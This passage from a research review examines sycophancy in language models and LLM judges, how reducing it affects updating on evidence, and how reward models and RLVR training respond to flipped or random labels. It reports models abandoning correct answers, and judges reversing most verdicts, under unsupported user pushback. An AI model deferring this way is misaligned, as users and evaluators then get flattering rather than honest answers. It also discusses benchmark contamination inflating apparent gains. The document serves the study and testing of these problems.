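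Much of the effect of "we" may come from the wording of the question. Someone who is told that "we" think the answer is X, and is then asked what "we" think, could reasonably answer X without believing it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task. They also used a version that ends with "What do you think the answer is?", which is a fairer test of whether a shared opinion is more persuasive.

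Varying the user's claimed expertise, the user's claimed authority over the model, or the pressure not to disappoint the user changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. How confidently the user stated the opinion mattered more.

Seo and colleagues also separated helpful changes from harmful ones. Averaged over topics, models abandoned 19.5% of their correct answers when the user gave an incorrect opinion, and corrected 52.8% of their wrong answers when the user gave a correct one. Larger models resisted incorrect opinions better but were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user supported a different wrong answer.

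### Whether yielding is irrational

Researchers disagree about whether it is always a mistake for a model to change its answer because of an unsupported opinion. Bhalla and Gligorić argue that the sentences they add contain no evidence or argument, so any change in the answer must be a response to social or linguistic pressure. Shapira and colleagues treat the user's belief as information, though usually weak. In their view, yielding to it is ordinary updating from the prompt, which becomes sycophancy when the model gives the belief more weight than it deserves.

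Even an ideal reasoner would sometimes change its answer after hearing a user's bare opinion, mostly on questions where it was already undecided. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user is right 60% of the time, independently of the model. By Bayes' theorem, the user's disagreement divides the odds that the model's answer is right by 1.5. A model that was 90% sure should then be 86% sure and keep its answer, while one that was 55% sure should drop to 45% and change it.

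Huang and Zhang's results partly fit this account. They first asked each model about every moral story 21 times to see how settled its verdict was. Across the ten models, the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where the model was undecided than on those where all 21 verdicts agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten least settled stories.

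But the opinion also changed Sonnet 5's verdict on 17.5% more of the stories on which it had been unanimous. Twenty-one identical verdicts suggest that the model would give the same verdict at least 87% of the time. If that frequency reflects its confidence, the user would have to be right more than 87% of the time to justify a change, and nothing in the prompt suggested that the user was that reliable. Unanimous stories were so common that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions.

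GPT-5 mini responded about eight times as strongly to a user's stated opinion as to a challenge. This is also hard to explain if the model treats what users say purely as evidence. When the only possible verdicts are "wrong" and "acceptable", rejecting one implies the other, so an opinion and a challenge carry nearly the same information.

Shapira and colleagues found that models adopted an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. This is evidence of some special deference to users, even if sycophancy is not the main reason models adopt such claims.

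These experiments can't show how much a user's opinion should change a model's confidence, because they seldom include information about how often the user is right. Even with that information, Bayes' theorem would give the correct change only if the model's initial confidence was accurate. Also testing whether the model responds to good evidence avoids some of this difficulty.

### What reducing sycophancy does to updating

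*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) measures responses to pressure and to evidence separately. *Unsupported yielding* is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the user suggests a wrong answer and asks, "Are you sure?" *Rational updating* is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct after the model receives a reference note with supporting evidence. A good model should have a low rate of unsupported yielding and a high rate of rational updating.

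Before any extra training, four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters yielded to pressure on some correct answers and updated some wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B yielded on 70.5% of its correct answers and updated 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B yielded on only 17.1% but still updated 53.7%, so a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. When the researchers presented the same note as the user's own opinion, updating fell by 7 to 15 percentage points in every model.

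They then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. One set of training examples rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, and another rewarded changing a wrong answer in response to evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, when the evidence was a reference note.

| Dataset | Yielding, pressure examples only | Updating, pressure examples only | Yielding, both sets | Updating, both sets |
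|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training against yielding made this model much worse at using evidence on EX-FEVER and AQuA but better at updating on PopQA. Training on both sets of examples avoided the loss on EX-FEVER but increased yielding on AQuA. The trade-off between resisting pressure and using evidence is therefore common but not inevitable. Training on the pressure examples increased yielding on all four datasets in Qwen3-8B, the model that yielded least before training.

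The trade-off is less uniform than Ma and colleagues' count suggests. They report it on three of the four datasets for Llama-3.1-8B after training on pressure examples alone. One of the three is TruthfulQA, where updating rose by 0.1 points with a reference note and fell by only 3 points when the user presented the evidence.

Methods that don't involve training can have the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues tried prompts that discourage deference to the user and, in open models, activation steering. When these reduced agreement with users, they also tended to reduce the use of reliable sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones.

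To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in each of two small models and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also corrected their answers less often when a credible source pointed to the right one. Their general abilities stayed largely intact, and they could still learn arbitrary labels from demonstrations, so the ability they lost differs from the one that neutral-label tests measure. Separate searches for the weights behind sycophancy and the weights behind updating from reliable sources overlapped by about a third.

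Asking a model to consider the opposite opinion may be more selective. Bhalla and Gligorić gave models ten worked examples in which the answerer considers what it would say if the user had taken the other side, and then if the user had given no opinion. On the contested questions, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain, but it made Claude Haiku 4.5 lean further against the user. Telling models not to be sycophantic was less reliable and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a follow-up test with real evidence, and it still responded to that evidence.

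### False memories and pressure in LLM judges

An LLM judge may face similar pressure if someone can question its verdict. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted a test of "choice blindness" for LLM judges. Choice blindness is people's frequent failure to notice when an experimenter swaps something they chose for something they rejected. In another of the paper's experiments, human annotators missed most such swaps.

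Fifteen LLM judges compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. In one condition, the next message calmly misstated the judge's choice and asked the judge to elaborate. For example, a judge that had chosen B would read, "Great, so you preferred Response A". In another, the message stated the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider.

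Most judges could tell what they had chosen but abandoned it when the user disagreed. Nine of the fifteen judges accepted the false description of their choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Under open pressure from the user, however, the median rate of yielding was 91.4% among thirteen judges (a coding error affected the other two).

The false description mainly tests whether a judge checks the conversation, which still contains its original choice. Wu repeated the test with judges that had stated their choice without explaining it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false description 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, and three other judges also became significantly more likely to accept it. Six judges still rejected it almost every time, so they did not need their earlier reasoning to notice the error.

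Yielding under pressure is harder to assess. The responses came from a dataset of human preferences on which researchers and annotators agreed only 63% of the time. If a judge's task is to predict what people prefer, a person's stated preference is relevant evidence and could justify changing a verdict on a close pair, but it is much less likely to justify changing nine verdicts in ten. To measure excessive deference, an experimenter could use pairs with a clear winner and compare how often the judge changes its verdict after an unexplained opinion and after a specific, correct criticism.

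*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine frontier models as judges on tasks that mostly have reference labels, such as detecting toxic text and unsafe responses. Each judge gave a verdict and then faced up to ten rounds of pushback. The table shows the average share of items on which a judge's verdict differed from its original one.

| Pushback | Two-way verdict, after 1 round | Two-way verdict, after 10 rounds | Five-point rating, after 1 round | Five-point rating, after 10 rounds |
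|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A claim of expertise | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| A claim that three reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The five-point ratings look more stable partly because the researchers counted a change only if the rating moved by at least two points.

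According to the paper's summary, every judge reversed 25% to 71% of its verdicts under fixed pushback. That range seems to reflect differences between tasks rather than between judges, because it matches the task averages for two-way verdicts when the user claimed that three reviewers disagreed. Those averages ran from 25% for detecting toxic text to 71% for telling AI-written text from human writing.

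After one fixed challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 7%. Without pressure, all nine judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a question, added irrelevant characters or reordered the arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest, at 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure, a weakness that repeating the question alone would not reveal.

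Some verdicts change even when the test is repeated exactly. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of responses ten times each, with its temperature set to zero to minimise randomness. Its verdicts varied on only ten of the pairs, where the flip rate averaged 32.2%. The average across all 50 pairs was 6.4%.

*Jagged Judges* also reports that 56% to 63% of the changes under fixed pushback moved away from the reference label, as did 70% with the adaptive persuader. The researchers conclude that pressure usually makes verdicts worse. But a judge that starts with 60% accuracy and reverses verdicts at random will also make about 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. The figures therefore show that the judges were poor at telling when an objection was justified, but not that they gave up correct verdicts more readily than incorrect ones.

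The researchers deliberately chose difficult items, which raised the rates. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the share of verdicts that changed under fixed pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. The best predictor of a reversal was disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure, with an average absolute correlation of 0.59. This fits Huang and Zhang's finding of larger effects on unsettled questions, although the initial disagreement may also mean that some reference labels are doubtful.

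## Reversed labels in training data

Most of the tests described so far reverse a label in a trained model's prompt. Experimenters can also reverse labels in the training data. Accuracy often falls surprisingly little when they do, which can make it seem that the model ignores its labels and relies on what it already knew. For reward models, a short calculation gives another explanation.

### Why rankings survive flipped labels

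The standard training loss for a preference pair is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Each step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so the scores change most when a label contradicts a confident prediction.

Suppose many people compare responses A and B, and a share p of them prefer A. The changes from labels favoring A and labels favoring B balance when the model also gives A a probability p of being preferred. The margin, which is A's score minus B's, then equals the log-odds of p.

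Now suppose that a fault swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share f of the pairs. The data will show A as chosen in two cases: when a person preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or when a person preferred B and the label flipped. The recorded preference for A is therefore

p′ = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p

The table shows what this does to a pair in which 80% of people prefer A.

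| Labels flipped | Recorded preference for A | Margin the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 22% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 38% | −0.49 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 |

A keeps the higher score at every flip rate below 50%, so the model can still rank the pair correctly. But the margin halves at a flip rate of about 22% and shrinks by almost two thirds at 30%. In general, the margin halves when the flip rate f reaches s/(1 + s)², where s is the square root of p/(1 − p). This flip rate is close to 25% for near-ties and about 15% for a pair on which 95% of people agree.

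The calculation assumes unlimited data. In a real dataset, a small majority is easier to miss than a large one. With 30% of labels flipped, a model would need roughly nine times as many comparisons of this pair to rank it as reliably as before, so some loss of accuracy is normal.

High accuracy after 30% of labels are flipped is not evidence that a model relies on its prior, because a model that learned only from the labels would also be accurate. The two kinds of model differ when more than half the labels are flipped. If a model that learns only from labels ranks 65% of pairs correctly with 30% of labels flipped, it should rank about 35% correctly with 70% flipped. A model with a strong and mostly correct prior would do better. When half the labels are flipped, any pattern left in the scores must come from something other than the labels.

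A low average flip rate can also hide reversed rankings. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the same formula but let the flip rate vary between pairs, because annotators probably make more mistakes on some texts than on others. If 80% of labels flip on a quarter of the pairs and none flip on the rest, the average is only 20%, but the model will learn the wrong ranking for that quarter.

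Xu and colleagues try to correct for reversed labels by estimating the probability that each pair's label is flipped, based on the length of the responses, how predictable the text is and how strongly the model prefers one response. When the estimate is above 50%, training can favour the response that was recorded as rejected. This could repair mislabelled pairs, but it could also overrule correct labels that contradict the model's prior.

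### Annotators who miss a swap

Labels can be reversed by accident. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. People found the error only months after the dataset's release, when they inspected the data by hand.

Annotators may not catch such errors even in their own choices. In the original choice-blindness experiment, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped some of the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. Hall and colleagues (2012) secretly changed people's answers to a survey on moral and political questions, and people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

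Wu tested LLM judges using false descriptions of their choices, then adapted the method for human annotators. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that said the person had selected it. People did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

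One participant chose an answer explaining that people associated Venus, the morning star, with the devil. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The written reasons suggest that full confusion was less common than the 91% implies. In 42 of the 200 trials (21%), the reason described the response on the screen. In 69 trials (34.5%), it described the response the person had actually chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either. People objected in the other 18. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who never objected during the task described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

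The experiment is also weak evidence of how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Wu swapped the responses only after people had chosen, so their recorded choices would still have been correct. The page showed one response without its letter, whereas many annotation tools keep both responses in view. The result does show that people would often leave a recording error uncorrected, and that asking for a written reason is a poor way to check a label. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is better evidence of noisy labels.

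### Reward models trained on flipped pairs

Wu then trained reward models on 160,800 preference pairs from the same dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with 2 billion. The test data for both came from 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels.

DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, which left it at chance level. Its average margin fell much faster, halving with 16.3% of labels flipped. Gemma's margin halved at 32.6%. If a model fit the labels exactly, its margin would halve at 25% or earlier, so Gemma's figure must partly reflect how Wu trained the model or fitted the curve.

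More individual verdicts also changed than the drop in accuracy suggests. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by less than a point, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

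As the labels became less informative, DeBERTa's scores depended more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. At 50%, it fell back to 0.15, but the scores had bunched together near zero. The rank correlation, which such bunching does not affect, was 0.39. A reward model that has learned nothing from its labels may therefore still have a moderate tendency to score longer responses higher.

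Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed how DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact and changed 23% of DeBERTa's rankings. Wu considers this worrying because people are probably most likely to miss a swap when the two responses are close.

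This result is hard to explain. If people are evenly split over a pair, flipping its labels keeps the split even and should do no harm. Flipping clear pairs should do the most damage, because the labels are then wrong where the model is most confident. Wu's argument that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns holds for correct labels, but a flipped label on a clear pair contradicts the model's prediction more strongly and changes its scores more. Some pairs with small margins may have been difficult for the model even though people largely agreed about them, which could explain why flipping them does harm. The mild effect of flipping clear pairs would still need another explanation.

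Wu tested whether the damage affected best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The test used 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each. Wu measured the quality of the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection improved this quality score by 0.335 when the reward model picking the responses was trained on unflipped labels, and by almost nothing when 50% of its training labels were flipped.

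The reward models' own scores kept rising with N even when 50% of the labels were reversed, which Wu describes as an illusion of progress. The scores would rise with any scoring method, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of four. A rising reward score is therefore not evidence that selection works.

In an earlier study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained four reward models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on four preference datasets. They concluded that performance does not suffer until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. At 30%, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. But guessing is right half the time, so a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of that peak by guessing. The lowest figure, for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, could therefore mean that the model had lost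 most of what it had learned.

Shen and colleagues' other results agree with Wu's and with the calculation. As more labels were flipped, the models' probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing. This made some models better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. On UltraFeedback, the average mismatch fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were flipped, presumably because the original model was overconfident.

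A small loss of accuracy in a reward model may still matter for the model it trains. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which raising the flip rate by 10% could reduce the trained model's win rate against other responses by 30%.

### Random and wrong rewards in mathematics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. A language model writes several answers to a problem, and the program compares each with a reference answer, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common training method, then makes answers with above-average rewards for that problem more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

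*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes errors in these rewards with two rates: a, the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward, and b, the chance that a correct answer earns none. The chance of a reward is then 1 − a − b higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. If both rates equal f, the difference is 1 − 2f, the same factor that weakens the recorded preference in a reward model's data. If a coin toss decides each reward, the difference is 0 and the model should learn nothing useful. If every wrong answer and no correct answer earns a reward, the difference is −1 and the model should learn to give wrong answers.

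*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
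| The untrained model's most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when their rewards were random or wrong. Qwen models also gained much less on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. On that test, rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

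The "wrong answer" condition rewards one particular mistake that the model already tends to make, so it is not a true inversion. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these mistakes come from mostly sound reasoning. The model also has to finish its solution and state an answer to earn the reward, so it may learn good habits even when the reference answer is wrong.

### Clipping, contamination or strength

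The effect of random rewards is harder to explain. Most of the rewarded answers were correct, but so were most of the unrewarded ones, so the pushes towards and away from correct answers should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the model. In a typical setting, training stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its previous value. A token with a probability of 10% reaches that limit at 12%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because the limit would be 108%. The random pushes therefore no longer cancel exactly, and the net effect favours what the model was already likely to do.

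Before training with random or wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It solved 61% of problems when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. The training raised the share of solutions with code to 90% or more. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, did worse when it wrote code, and most of its gain came from dropping the code. Code doesn't explain the whole effect, because the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained when Shao and colleagues refused to reward any solution containing Python.

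When Shao and colleagues switched off clipping, random rewards no longer produced a consistent gain, although separate runs varied a lot. The first version of their paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision attributes the gain to clipping.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter, because a small consistent effect accumulates over hundreds of updates while random effects tend to cancel. Their unclipped runs are better evidence against the clipping account, but results vary so much by chance that a handful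 of runs from each research group can't show which group is right.

A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the choice-blindness team) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%, although it had not seen the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Qwen had evidently memorised much of MATH-500.

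Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for five-step and ten-step problems. Here, as the two error rates predict, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and a truly inverted reward, given for every wrong answer, made performance collapse.

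Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from contamination rather than mathematical ability. The contamination claim is well supported for MATH-500, but the experiment does not rule out a role for mathematical ability, because long arithmetic differs from competition problems in more than its novelty. For example, a habit of writing solutions in code may help with a word problem but do little for a ten-step calculation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that random and wrong rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorised answers.

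Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the effect depends on how strong the model is. They found that random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did not show the same gain, though Shao and colleagues had found that it improved after more training. The Llama result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues say that both the Llama model's base version and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

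Chen and colleagues' mathematical argument for this explanation may help explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve. Suppose a model writes G answers to a problem and n of them are correct. When a coin toss replaces the true reward, the expected loss in the push towards correct answers is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But n(G − n)/G is also the whole push that true rewards would have provided. Random rewards remove all of it on average, and a strong model loses less only because true rewards would have given it a smaller push.

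Some of the improvement may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat what a simple prompt achieves without training. The gains look smaller by that standard, since beginning each solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports a gain of 19.4% from a prompt unrelated to the task, nearly as much as from training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the model scored higher without the usual chat formatting, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that higher score.

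*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points the same way. It replaced the training problems with random tokens and gave random rewards. The outcome for an OLMo-2 model depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce. Random tokens cannot teach a model mathematics or trigger recall of a particular problem, so any ability that appears must already have been there.

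These explanations are partly compatible. Clipping may strengthen a habit, which could be recalling an answer, writing code or following the required format. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### How much noise is harmless

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that a faulty dataset led to the conclusion that wrong answers can train a model almost as well as correct ones. If that conclusion were right, developers could spend much less effort checking their data. Zhu and Kang examined the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer written in a different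 form.

After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with wrong answers only. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and about as well as a model rewarded only for its format. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between training on wrong and correct answers was 5 points. The correction therefore makes wrong answers look more harmful, but the model trained on them still beat the untrained one on a single attempt per problem. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model.

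The rewards during training help explain the result. The model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong answers as from the correct ones, because the wrong answers were its own earlier mistakes and it could earn reward by repeating them. When Zhu and Kang instead used random whole numbers as the reference answers, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its score before training.

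"Wrong rewards" can therefore mean at least four different things, with different results for the same model:

| What earns a reward | Result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| A coin toss | Large gain on MATH-500 (Shao and colleagues), no reliable gain on new arithmetic (Wu and colleagues) |
| The model's own common mistake | Large gain on MATH-500 (Shao and colleagues), but 9 points below training on correct answers (Zhu and Kang) |
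| A random whole number | Worse than no training (Zhu and Kang) |
| Every wrong answer | Rapid collapse on new arithmetic (Wu and colleagues) |

The studies of partial noise disagree as well. Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%, and they conclude that no level of noise is safe. The overall trend is convincing, but the loss at 10% could be due to chance, because a score of 75% on a test of 500 problems has a standard error of about two points.

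*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) found little harm when up to 30% of the training problems had wrong answers. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, but Llama models did worse in mathematics from 50% onwards, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. The Llama models' rewards during training stayed nearly the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that they were memorising the answers.

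Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers add noise. Zhu and Kang note that Lv and colleagues (2025), who reported good results with up to 40% noise, had flipped individual rewards at random. A model that writes many answers to one problem can still learn from such rewards, because correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones as long as fewer than half the rewards flip. A wrong reference answer does not average out, because the correct answer to that problem never earns a reward, however often the model finds it.

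Human labeling errors resemble wrong reference answers more than random flips. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. All five models they tested, which had 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. The test questions had also been corrected, so errors in them are unlikely to explain the gap.

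### Prior ability and old benchmarks

When a model improves after training on correct labels, the gain reflects both what it learned from the labels and what it could already do. Training the same model on random rewards gives a baseline, as repeating the natural condition does in a test with prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so only about 7.7 points depended on the rewards being correct. This split is rough because the two effects may not simply add up.

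Without this baseline, researchers can credit a training method for gains that came from the model's prior. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the other models. Much of the research in this area had used only Qwen models.

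The choice of test matters just as much. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, and similar signs in its successor, Qwen3. Testing on problems written after a model's training data was collected removes the benefit of remembered answers, but not other parts of the prior, such as good habits or a better grasp of the required format.

Rahman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model's prior affects how it responds to wrong labels, because they changed the prior. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had failed to learn anything general from noisy rewards. After the researchers pretrained it further on mathematical text and then trained it on solutions with the reasoning written out, it improved on new problems despite the noise. Training on the reasoning was essential, and the extra pretraining strengthened its effect.

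## Using inversion tests in routine checks of evaluators

Some tools for checking LLM judges already include a reversal. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from RAND, a US policy research organisation. In its "label flip" test, a language model rewrites a response to break the grading rule while keeping the same topic and structure. A reliable judge should reverse its verdict. Other tests change only the layout, wording or length, and the judge should keep its verdict. Teams that use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can also run the tool on their own logs to test their judges.

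The first results come from very few items. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, researchers edited 16 logs so that they broke the grading rules. Three judges each gave the expected verdict on 14 of the 16 (87.5%), and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11 (68.75%). This three-log gap is too small to rank the judges.

Other checks of evaluators use fewer reversals. The audit in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) covers accuracy, bias towards long answers, unreadable output and whether verdicts change when two answers swap places, but its listed measures do not include a reversed reference or criterion. Reward-model benchmarks such as RM-Bench check whether the better response gets the higher score, and an ordinary reward model's input contains no label to reverse.

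The most complete published check is *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). The judges read a log of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers rewrote the policy without changing its meaning by rearranging sentences, using synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Separately, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

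| Judge | Verdicts that differ between identical runs | Additional changes after equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

All but one of the changes in the last column were from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should be. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to meaningful ones. Their figures don't support this, because for every judge, changing the standard had more than four times the effect of rewording it. The figures do show that wording affects some verdicts. They also show that a test without repeat runs would have given a misleading result for GPT-5.4-mini, whose verdicts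 changed often but mostly at random.

### Requests from opposite political sides

AI developers also reverse the political side of a request to check whether their models treat both sides equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two answers in a pair may argue for opposite positions, but they should be equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, with 97% of its pairs graded even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 94%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest score at 66%.

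The grader is itself an LLM judge. Anthropic checked it against two other models, which agreed with it on 92% and 94% of pairs, while human graders in a similar task agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement is reassuring but cannot reveal a bias that the models share. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a manual check found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed even though one response had not engaged with the request. An inversion test could check the grader more directly by pairing a detailed argument for one party with a thin one for the other, then exchanging the parties in a second pair. The grader should judge both pairs equally uneven.

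OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics and uses five versions of a question for each, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more bias than conservative ones, but this difference could come from the questions as well as from the models, because the five versions are not exact reversals. In one set, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", while the liberal versions are about reproductive choices and the conservative ones are about attitudes to having children young.

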